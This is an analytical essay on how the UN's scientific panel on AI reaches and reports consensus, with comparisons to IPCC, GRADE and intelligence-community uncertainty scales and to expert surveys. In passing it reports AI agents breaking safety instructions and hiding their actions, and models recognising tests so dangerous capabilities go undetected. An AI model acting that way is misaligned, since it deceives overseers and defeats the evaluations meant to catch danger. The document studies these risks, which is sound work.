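Negotiators dropped the two tiers and created a single body of 40 individuals. Rejecting a council of states made sense if governments wanted an independent panel, but it did not require them to leave out a right of dissent for the experts. Members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel can record a differing view, and no government approves the report's text.

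### Rules the members had to write themselves

The resolution does not define consensus or set a voting threshold, and it does not mention outside review or what happens to a member who disagrees. Oweke explains that governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles. The scientific panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs set its rules of procedure, whereas in the climate panel a plenary of governments does this.

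Neither the UN's FAQ nor the July report sets out any rules of procedure or conflict-of-interest policy that the panel has since adopted. Both mainly restate duties set elsewhere. The FAQ cites the resolution's disclosure requirement. The report adds that members are UN "experts on mission", which means that each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

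A member who owns shares in an AI company satisfies the resolution by disclosing them, but the resolution does not specify whether that member may then draft the passage on the company's models. It also does not require anyone to publish the disclosures.

The panel's dependence on UN staff raises a similar question. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims, to run the secretariat, and preferred to draw on agencies across the UN system. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. Three people from the United Nations University helped edit and draft the July report, and nine officials from UN bodies served as rapporteurs. To protect the panel's independence, the three drafters answer to the panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters.

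### What the July report records

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their report on 1 July. In between, they met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. At the launch, according to an automatic transcript published by the UN, Maria Ressa said they had written the report "in about a month and a half".

The United Nations report describes the panel's mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". The resolution asks for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and does not use the report's wording. The panel has therefore stated a higher standard for itself than governments required.

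In the disclaimer, which uses the phrase "broad consensus", the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". Ressa said that with 40 scientists, "You build toward the center", and that the result is "the minimum we all agree on". These are three different standards. If all 40 members accept everything in the report, the disclaimer is unnecessary. If the text sits at the centre of opinion, some members must think it too alarming and others too mild. Readers can't tell which standard the report meets, because it contains no vote, threshold or dissent by a named member.

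The report records some disagreements among other researchers, but with very uneven care. It is most careful with economic forecasts. One cautious estimate is that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while other forecasters expect output to be 5 to 7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold and wages fall sharply. These estimates don't all measure the same thing, but the report cites the studies, so readers can check them, and explains that forecasters make different assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and how much new work it creates.

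A box on elections is much less useful. It describes faked recordings of politicians and an election that a court annulled, then adds that "some experts" associate recent cases with AI-enabled interference while others contest this. It doesn't name or count the experts on either side, and it gives no reference for the dispute. It identifies Romania as the country with the annulled election only in a footnote.

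Near the end, the members list seven areas in which they "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", among them jobs, the environment and the use of AI to make biological weapons. The list helps officials, but it doesn't record disagreement, since forty people could all agree that the evidence is thin.

The report's most important omission is the disagreement about future progress. At the launch, Bengio said that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, though he saw no evidence of one, and that others expect the rapid trend to continue. He added that economists usually reach different conclusions because they picture the next few years of AI differently. Many other disputes therefore depend on this one. Yet the report's passage on possible trajectories gives a single sequence, from early AI agents to self-improving ones and "exponential acceleration of the technology". It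 mentions shortages of energy and data as obstacles but cites no one who expects them to halt progress.

Members also agreed on some policy judgements that go beyond findings. They wrote that banning all access to generative AI for minors would conflict with useful applications in education and health, and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. They called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. All three judgements may be sensible, but a panel that promises not to prescribe policy has particular reason to show whether its members were united on them.

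### Errors in the summary

The panel worked quickly, and as a result the executive summary does not match the chapters in places. According to the summary, "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new". The chapter on the economy gives roughly 60%, starts from 1940 and limits the figure to the United States. The summary also credits automated laboratories with a more than tenfold increase in the speed of discovering materials. In the chapters, the tenfold increase is in the amount of data the laboratories produce, which is a much weaker claim because more data may not speed up discovery by the same amount.

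These mistakes don't affect the main conclusions, but they are in the part that most officials will read. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. People who read only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish therefore can't check the summary against the full text.

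Outside reviewers might have caught these problems, but the report's account of its process mentions no outside review and describes "wider consultation with external experts" as something still to come. The February 2026 safety report, by comparison, had dozens of outside reviewers. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, nevertheless described the findings as "independently verified" in a UN announcement. The panel's members are independent of the UN, but they wrote the report, so their agreement isn't independent verification.

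### Method, emphasis and the definition of AI

A week after the launch, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University argued in Tech Policy Press that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements. Dignum was not opposed to the idea of a panel, having served on the UN body that proposed it. They asked the panel to publish its method, including its threshold for consensus and its treatment of minority views, along with meeting summaries and responses to expert comments. They also wanted calibrated wording for uncertainty.

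The critics' complaint about emphasis is weaker. They say the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, in line with the research of some prominent members, and covers the harms and inequalities of existing systems in less depth. But only two of the eight findings in its central chapter are mainly about the abilities of advanced AI and the difficulty of controlling it. The others cover subjects such as market concentration, neglected languages, disinformation and children's rights. The critics have a better case against how the panel presented its work, since its web page calls the failure of safeguards to keep pace with AI the "central warning". Without a published method, outsiders cannot tell how the members chose that warning over, say, the exclusion of most of the world's languages.

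The Umeå group also noticed that the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems but uses such evidence. For example, a box on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model cites Anthropic's announcement. Leaving the evidence out would have been worse, because few outsiders had access to the model, but the panel could have stated next to each figure who produced it.

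A related problem arises when the panel draws on its members' own research. A box on why language models produce fluent falsehoods adapts an article by panel member Bernhard Schölkopf and a co-author, and the estimate that over 1,000 languages are ready for inclusion in AI comes from a paper co-written by Anna Korhonen, another member. Requiring someone else to review such passages would be an easy precaution, even though experts of this rank will often be the right people to cite and the references are open.

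Eryk Salvaggio raised a more basic objection, to the report's definition of AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares it with earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and that people design to work with some autonomy. The OECD removed both references to people in 2023. The European Union restored the word "designed" in its 2024 AI Act. The UN panel describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio argues that policymakers who start from this definition will be slower to hold developers responsible.

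The comparison is accurate, but the effect is uncertain. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the same report states elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. The definition still matters in a consensus document, because members may accept it as a harmless preliminary while readers take it as the considered view of 40 experts. Salvaggio sees the influence of Bengio's concern with existential risk in the wording, but there is no way to check this because the report doesn't record who drafted the definition or whether anyone proposed another.

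### Donors and replies

The resolution invites voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, on condition that the contributions are public. The July report acknowledges support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which the Umeå group describes as a private fund rooted in technology wealth. The report does not state amounts or conditions, or distinguish money from help in kind. The group stressed that this was not evidence of capture. It proposed a common pool for donations, so that nobody could link a donor's money to a particular output, and a standing committee to decide when a member must step aside. Tech Policy Press disclosed that it had also received Omidyar money.

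In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. These ties don't show that a donor changed the panel's text. But the panel's authority depends on its independence from the industry, and a list of names without amounts does little to answer suspicions of donor influence.

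The UN's standing assurances mostly concern its own influence over the panel. It states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. It addresses members' own interests by pointing to their duty to disclose them.

Bengio and Ressa defended the panel's independence from governments at the launch, before most of this criticism appeared. Bengio said that truth "gets distorted" when it mixes with preferences, and cited the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries. People who had seen that process had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. Ressa argued that a report without recommendations is usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". These are good arguments against letting governments edit the text, but they don't explain why the members' own differences should stay private, since publishing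 a scientist's dissent would not give any government a say.

The panel may also be less separate from governments than Bengio suggested. In the closing pages of its report, it offers to take on "new tasks as set by Member States", although the resolution does not give states the power to assign it tasks.

### The September brief

The panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. The brief concerned the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The resolution allows such briefs between annual reports. In its July report, the panel had suggested the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance as subjects, but had promised to respond to pressing issues as they arose.

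The panel released the text as an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders would have it during the General Assembly's high-level week, according to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). On UN documents, "unedited" normally means that the organisation's editors have not finished editing the language and layout, so the label doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the science.

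The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), attributes the findings to "the Panel" but doesn't explain who drafted them, whether all 40 members approved them or who outside the panel read them. It doesn't repeat the July claim of broad consensus either. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. This brief came about two months after the incident, and even the press release looks hurried, since it prints the same sentence twice in one member's quotation.

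The lack of an account matters more here than in July because the claims are bolder. The press release calls overlooked cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" of the breach. It then raises what it describes as a graver concern, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. "In simple terms," it concludes, "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling." Xinhua put that phrase in its headline. It left out the panel's caution that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control.

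In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) asked why the panel had chosen this incident. They argued that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model and had sidelined established rules on liability. They also complained of the panel's "structural opacity".

Both explanations could be true, since OpenAI could have failed to isolate its test and the agents could also have pursued a goal that nobody intended. The dispute is over which failure matters more, and the answer affects what governments do next. If the main problem was oversight, they can start with liability and inspections, with which they have long experience. If it was training, those measures may not work on more capable agents, and research on controlling such agents becomes more urgent. The press release favours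 the training explanation, although it also recommends adapting incident reporting and independent scrutiny from aviation and medicine. Some of the 40 members may have favoured the oversight explanation, but the panel has no differing-views note where they could have said so.

Waiting a few weeks for outside review would have made the brief too late for the leaders in New York. The panel could still have met its deadline and attached a paragraph on who wrote the brief, who read it and how many members agreed with its ranking of the two concerns.

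The members have more time to prepare the next annual report, which is due before the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, and have promised to consult more widely. Governments cannot change the text of the panel's reports, but the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel or close it down at a review of the Global Digital Compact planned for 2027.

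## Grading evidence and stating confidence

The Umeå group asked the UN panel to use calibrated wording for uncertainty. The IPCC is an obvious model. Its authors normally attach a level of confidence or a defined term for probability to each main finding, so readers can tell a finding based on decades of measurements from one based on a few model runs.

### Evidence and agreement

The three working groups of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) once graded evidence and stated confidence in different ways. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), Working Group I mainly used words for probability, Working Group III rated evidence and agreement, and Working Group II combined levels of confidence with words for probability. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave them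 a common system.

A team of authors first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion. The team also rates agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a grid of nine cells, and confidence increases towards the cell with robust evidence and high agreement. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high.

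Authors may assign different levels of confidence to two findings in the same cell of the grid. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report those two ratings without a confidence level. In every case, they should include a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how they judged the evidence and the agreement.

Confidence is not a probability, so "medium confidence" does not mean a 50% chance. For probabilities, authors use seven likelihood terms with fixed ranges, such as "likely" for 66 to 100% and "very likely" for 90 to 100%. They should use these terms for an event only if their confidence is high or very high, and they then need not state the confidence level. An IPCC reader who sees "likely" without a confidence level can therefore assume that the authors' confidence is at least high.

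Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that groups tend to converge on one view, become overconfident in it, and stay too close to figures from earlier editions. They suggested that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Maria Ressa described a similar convergence on the UN panel when she said its members "build toward the center."

Authors seem to have widely adopted the system, but they mostly grade claims they are sure of. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which uses IPCC statements to test language models, notes that very-low-confidence statements are largely missing from the final reports. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses 770 graded claims from two American climate assessments that use a similar scale. Of these claims, 76% were rated high or very high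 confidence, and only 13 were rated low confidence.

The IPCC guidance encourages this pattern by limiting low-confidence findings to "areas of major concern". That works for climate science, which has plenty of firm findings to report. Findings on many of the questions officials ask about advanced AI would be low-confidence, so an AI report would often need to use the exception for areas of major concern, which would surely include loss of control.

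### Medicine and intelligence

Medicine uses a scale with more fixed steps. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines certainty as how sure reviewers are that the true effect lies in a given range or on one side of a threshold. The scale has four levels (high, moderate, low and very low). More than 120 organisations use or endorse GRADE.

*Potential benefits of music-based therapies on rehabilitation outcomes*, a review of music therapy for people with multiple sclerosis, describes steps for grading evidence. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating of trial evidence by one level for each serious concern, such as bias or inconsistent or imprecise results, and by two levels for a very serious concern. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance if the effect is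 large. Reviewers who disagree about a rating can identify the step where their judgments differ.

Reviewers also grade each outcome separately. They might have high-certainty evidence that a drug prevents strokes but low-certainty evidence about a rare side effect. AI researchers could adopt separate grading more easily than the starting levels, because much of their evidence is benchmark scores, laboratory demonstrations and incident reports, which don't fit well into the division between trials and observational studies.

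American intelligence analysts use a scale of probability terms from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Each term covers a range of probabilities, and adjacent ranges meet but do not overlap.

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
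| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

Intelligence analysts call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". An AI report that used these terms would have to define them, since some readers will know one scale and some the other.

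The directive also bars analysts from putting a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have low confidence that an attack is very likely" would leave most readers unsure whether to worry. Analysts must also explain how a major judgement differs from the one in their previous report. However, the current version of the directive still doesn't define the levels of confidence, though it lists what confidence may rest on. According to a research note from NIU, the US National Intelligence University, agencies applied the levels inconsistently because the 2007 version left them undefined.

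### How readers understand the words

A fixed definition helps only if readers know it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this on 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability its authors had meant. One group saw only the sentences, while another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each probability term, with one group given the official range and the other a narrower one.

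When no range was printed, 53% of the volunteers' best estimates fell outside the official definition, compared with 41% when one was. Most errors were towards the middle of the scale. Volunteers who saw no ranges took "very likely" to mean 86% at the median, and a quarter read it as less than 70%. They took "very unlikely", which should mean less than 10%, to mean 33%. Printing the range lowered that to 17%, still above the official range.

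How readers interpret "very unlikely" matters most for AI, because authors might well use those words about a catastrophe. If scientists used them for a risk of one in twenty, a minister could think the risk was one in three. Budescu and colleagues had altered some sentences to balance the design, which produced awkward double negatives such as a "very unlikely" chance that heat waves will *not* become more frequent. But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word, so clumsy phrasing probably doesn't explain the result.

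*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study that followed in 2014, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the statements as closer to 50% than their authors intended. According to the journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma, 27% of readers who saw the usual format understood the terms as the IPCC defines them, compared with 40% of those who saw the numerical range in brackets. The ranges also brought readings in different languages closer together, which would help a body like the UN panel that publishes its summary in six languages.

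Most people, then, gave a different number from the one in front of them. Budescu told the journalists that readers' own views about the climate may have influenced their answers. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, suggest that the overlapping IPCC ranges may also confuse people. They ran a similar test with the American intelligence scale on 924 people, about half of them Australian. On average, readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% without definitions and 66% with the official range in brackets. Neither a link to a table nor a pop-up box helped much. In the 2014 study, too, readers opened the linked table only about one time in eight.

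The two studies measured accuracy differently, so the gap between 40% and 66% doesn't prove that the intelligence scale is clearer. Both studies support putting the range in the sentence. Budescu recommended that the IPCC always print it there, remove overlaps between ranges and move their boundaries closer to ordinary usage. Shreekant Gupta, an Indian IPCC author, wanted the panel to consider the idea carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, another Indian IPCC author, saw no need, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the present terms and none had seriously objected. But people who misread a word rarely notice, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that policymakers understood.

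The wording of a probability also affects which outcome readers think about. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* explains that people asked to complete "It is unlikely there will be a flood, because…" give reasons why it won't happen, while "There is a chance of flood" prompts reasons why it might. Calling an AI disaster "unlikely" and saying there is "a chance" of one may therefore leave officials with different impressions, even if the writers have the same probability in mind.

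### Hedges in the AI documents

The 2026 safety report's executive summary, introduction and account of its process don't define its terms for probability. Bengio and colleagues use "likely" in at least three ways. They forecast that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". They estimate from incomplete data that "adoption rates likely remain below 10%" in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They also write that risk management measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents", which is close to certain, since incidents already happen. An official can't tell whether the forecast about automation deserves as much trust as the statement about incidents.

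The 2025 edition's phrase for future progress, "anything from slow to extremely rapid", does not indicate which part of the range is most likely. The introduction to the 2026 edition states that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve", without a figure or a source.

The UN panel's summary uses "may" in two senses. It states that AI-assisted screening of scientific literature "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" in some settings, where "may" means that the evidence about a past event is weak. In the panel's warning about "catastrophic outcomes", the same word means that a future event is possible. The IPCC would express the first kind of uncertainty as a level of confidence and the second, if the evidence allowed it, as a likelihood. The summary also states that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, which is true but doesn't indicate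 how often they fail to do so.

A list of research priorities needs such a scale less, because calling a topic important is not a forecast. But the Singapore texts also contain forecasts. For example, Casper and Mindermann write that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years". A funder deciding between biosecurity and other work would want to know how likely they think this is.

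Bengio's team is more precise about the kind of evidence it has. Besides listing evidence gaps, the 2026 edition counts harm from AI-generated media among the risks with "robust empirical evidence". The executive summary adds that systematic data on how common and severe those harms are remain limited. Both can be true because researchers have firm evidence that the harm occurs but poor evidence of its extent. GRADE reviewers make the same distinction by grading each outcome separately, which a single label for the whole risk would hide.

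### The asterisk

The safety report also marks sources with an asterisk if an AI company published them or if company staff wrote most of them, so readers can see how much of a passage depends on the industry. The UN panel could easily do the same, given the complaint that it relies on developers' accounts of their own systems.

That share is often large. In a table of example systems in the 2026 edition, eleven of the twelve language models have asterisked references, the exception being Apertus, a Swiss academic model. A reader who refused to trust any asterisked source would learn almost nothing about the leading systems.

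The asterisk shows who published a source but not how good the research is. It can also miss company work. The same table has no asterisk beside AlphaFold 3 or PaLM-E, both largely the work of Google researchers, perhaps because peer-reviewed papers on them had appeared. The executive summary has no references and therefore no asterisks, so people who read only the summary don't see the warning, though they are the most likely to need it.

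### Proposals for AI

Researchers have begun to design ways of grading confidence in AI risk assessments, mostly for companies and assessors rather than for international reports. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a diagram for reporting confidence in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The diagram has at least four separate ratings: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and a numerical level of confidence. In an example about misuse for cyberattacks, the diagram shows a low numerical confidence beside the other ratings.

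Its definition of agreement is stricter than the IPCC's because agreement counts as high only if the assessors have different incentives. If ten employees of one developer all considered its model safe, their agreement would not count as high. The safety report's reviewers come from companies, civil society and governments, so its writers could apply this test if they recorded which reviewers accepted which claims.

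*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) concentrates on how assessors arrive at their estimates. It adapts the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, learn what the others think and then revise their own. Experts may correct plain misunderstandings this way, but one stated purpose is to reduce extreme variance, and an assessor with an extreme estimate may be the only one who has noticed a problem. The original estimates are therefore worth keeping. Under the framework, assessors are also asked to state their prior assumptions openly, which helps others see why two estimates differ.

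The most formal of the proposals, *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026), writes confidence as Conf(D | E), where D is a governance action and E is the available evidence. It sets four conditions:

- Stated confidence should match how often the judgements turn out right, where anyone can check.
- Fixed rules should govern how assessors combine evidence from different sources.
- An outsider should be able to retrace the steps from the evidence to the number.
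- When new evidence E′ arrives, the new level should depend only on the old level and on how probable E′ was, by a rule chosen in advance.

Under the last condition, a study can lower confidence if it exposes a flaw in earlier results, but not if it only supports them. The first condition is hard to meet for the risks that worry people most. Forecasters can check a thousand predictions about benchmark scores against the results, but they have no record of past losses of control to check a forecast against.

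Conf(D | E) also measures whether an action is warranted, not whether a claim is true. Bengio's team couldn't adopt it without breaking its rule against policy recommendations. A one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster may justify an expensive test but not a ban, and the choice between them depends on costs and values as well as evidence.

### Grading one claim

A claim in the 2026 executive summary shows how the IPCC grid would work on AI. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

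The first step is to split the claim, because Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to grade a cause and its effect separately. One part is an observed trend, and another is the conditional claim that if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test can miss something dangerous. A third possible reading, which the word "could" leaves open, is that a test has already missed something dangerous in a publicly available model.

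| Part of the claim | Evidence | Agreement | What to print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models distinguish tests from real use more often than a year earlier | Medium | High | Medium confidence |
| A model that behaves differently in tests can hide a dangerous capability from them | Medium | High | High confidence |
| Developers have already released models with capabilities they missed for this reason | Limited | Low | Only the two ratings |

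These ratings are defensible, but another grader could change any of them. In October 2025, Bengio's team cited a small number of mostly laboratory studies as evidence of the trend, which a strict grader would call limited evidence. By July 2026, the United Nations panel had also written that leading systems were becoming better at recognising tests, which supports a rating of medium. A grader would also have to decide whether several studies of one company's models count as one line of evidence or several.

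Agreement is just as hard to rate. The safety report, the Singapore Consensus and the UN panel all treat the problem as real, but Bengio had a role in all three, so they are not fully independent. A grader would rate agreement high by counting documents, but might rate it medium by counting independent groups.

The first two rows have identical ratings but different levels of confidence, which the IPCC guidance permits. Confidence differs because the second part follows almost directly from what a test is, while the first depends on measurements that a new batch of models could overturn. Evidence for the third part is limited almost by definition, because an undetected capability leaves few traces until someone uses it. The low rating for agreement is the least well supported entry in the table, since nobody has counted opinions on that question.

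None of the three parts supports a likelihood term, because no one has the data to estimate a probability. The graded version is longer than the original sentence, but a minister would learn from it that the trend is fairly well supported and that its consequences for released models are an open question. A researcher who disagreed could point to the particular rating they dispute.

### Objections to grading

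AI evidence ages quickly, which may limit the value of grading it, but ungraded claims age just as quickly and give readers less warning. GRADE already accounts for this because reviewers lower their certainty when evidence is indirect, and a study of last year's model is indirect evidence about this year's. Authors could also date each grade and, like intelligence analysts, explain any change. Readers would then have known whether new studies were the reason the wording on test recognition became firmer between October 2025 and February 2026.

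A better objection is that writing a traceable account for every claim in a long annual report would take months the writers don't have. They could start with the few dozen claims in the executive summary, since most officials read no further. Even so, if few AI experiments are repeated, most claims may end up at "medium", and readers learn very little from a scale that gives nearly everything the same grade.

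Others may object that graders can't rate studies by developers, because outsiders lack the models and data to check them. One reply is a rule that a finding based only on asterisked sources can't be graded as having robust evidence until an outsider reproduces it. This would give companies a reason to grant outsiders access, but it would treat very different statements alike. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models might help novices make biological weapons. Such an admission can bring regulation and bad publicity, so it is more credible than a claim that a product is safe, although a company may also want to advertise how powerful its models are. A grader has to weigh those motives case by case. ODNI expects its analysts to do so and to describe each important source's access,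 motivation and possible bias.

The most serious difficulty is that "medium confidence" can hide two opposed camps. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that AI will cause a certain kind of disaster. Their average is 50% if they all answer 50%, but also if five answer 5% and five answer 95%. "About as likely as not" would describe both averages, although no expert in the second group believes it. Mastrandrea and colleagues rule out using that phrase to express ignorance, but they don't say what to do when two camps are each sure of opposite answers.

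Confidence levels have a similar problem, because robust evidence with low agreement and limited evidence with high agreement could both be rated "medium". When experts disagree over good data, an official might ask the two sides what they dispute. If they instead share a view that hardly anyone has tested, the official might fund research. Printing the evidence and agreement ratings beside the confidence level removes this ambiguity and adds only four words.

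Those ratings still don't show whether low agreement means two opposed groups or ten different opinions. The panel could show this by publishing, without names, the written estimates that IPCC authors are supposed to make before their discussions. Surveys can also show it if they report the probabilities that opposed groups give. Under the IPCC guidance, teams should also decide early where they need a collective view and where they should describe a range of views. For a question like loss of control, describing the range is probably better. The safety report did so in 2025, but without numbers.

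## Expert surveys and forecasting studies: measuring disagreement

In a survey, each expert answers alone and the organisers publish the distribution of answers. The experts don't have to agree on wording, so they have no reason to soften it. A survey can show how many experts hold a view and how far apart they are, which the safety report, the Singapore Consensus and the UN panel's report do not. But the people who write the questions and choose the respondents can influence the result, much as drafters can influence a report.

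### Ranking research areas

The Singapore Consensus lists research priorities without ranking them. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to produce a ranking in *Expert Survey*. Their survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, came out in May 2025, the same month as the first Singapore edition.

The survey's organizers divided technical safety research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written about those areas. Only 53, about one in ten, took part. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated the areas within them on two five-point scales. "Importance" measured how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. "Tractability" measured how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two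 years would bring significant progress. An area's score is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25.

| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
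| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 44 | Access control for model weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | Mathematical analysis of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

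Practical testing and monitoring ranked high, and the theory of deep learning ranked last. The exact order means little, because each area had about five raters on average. The top-ranked area got its perfect score for importance from three people, and if a fourth had answered "neutral", it would have dropped to joint fourth. Different people also rated different areas, so an area may have scored higher only because its raters were more generous.

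The rankings also depend on the scoring rule. Access control, which protects a model's weights from theft, ties for third on importance alone but falls to 44th overall because few raters thought $10 million would achieve much. A government with $1 billion to spend should therefore consider the importance ratings first.

The averages also hide a split over verifiable architectures, an approach that aims to make an AI system's safety provable and the area with the highest variance. Only one set of twelve answers fits the published average, variance and number of raters for its tractability: five people gave the highest mark, three gave the lowest, and four chose something in between. The average of 3.33 is close to "neutral", which only two of the twelve chose. The Singapore text also includes mathematical guarantees of safety among its topics, but it does not show how sharply the subject divides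 specialists. Experts agreed most about detecting hidden capabilities, which 16 people rated.

O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them. The excluded areas include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as research on preventing AI from concentrating power. A funder could easily mistake their absence for a low priority, but it only reflects who answered the survey.

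Respondents may also have favoured their own fields, where a high score could attract money. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this bias. An earlier survey, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, found that alignment researchers could predict quite accurately how their colleagues would rate different lines of research. Researchers apparently already know what their colleagues think, so a published ranking is probably most useful to officials and funders outside the field.

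A more recent ranking, announced in Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, covers only AI security. Irregular, a security company, wrote the ranking paper with RAND, an American research organisation, and others, with input from more than 20 experts. It has separate top-ten lists for importance and cost-effectiveness, so readers can see the trade-off that a single score hides. The most cost-effective priorities are shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response, while the most important tend to need large institutions or governments. However, the agenda was written jointly, and the announcement gives no figures for how far the experts disagreed. For *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) asked a panel of 14 researchers, and then readers of an online forum, about disputes in alignment, and planned to compare the two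 groups' answers.

### The Delphi method

Unlike an ordinary survey, the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, lets respondents learn from one another without meeting. The organisers circulate everyone's answers and reasons anonymously, then ask for revised estimates. Because nobody knows who made which argument, a famous expert has less power to sway the others.

Organisers also need a rule for when to stop the survey. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025) lists three: stop when the answers agree, when they stop changing, or after a fixed number of rounds. That software study used the first rule and required the middle half of the answers to span no more than one point. This rule suits a team that needs a decision, but it measures disagreement poorly because the organisers keep going until most of the disagreement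 has disappeared.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert survey, fixed at three rounds, that ran between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed every round. Many of the experts are also listed as authors. The author list includes Stephen Casper and Brian Tse, who worked on the 2026 Singapore text, so the same people can contribute to a consensus document and give their own estimates in a survey.

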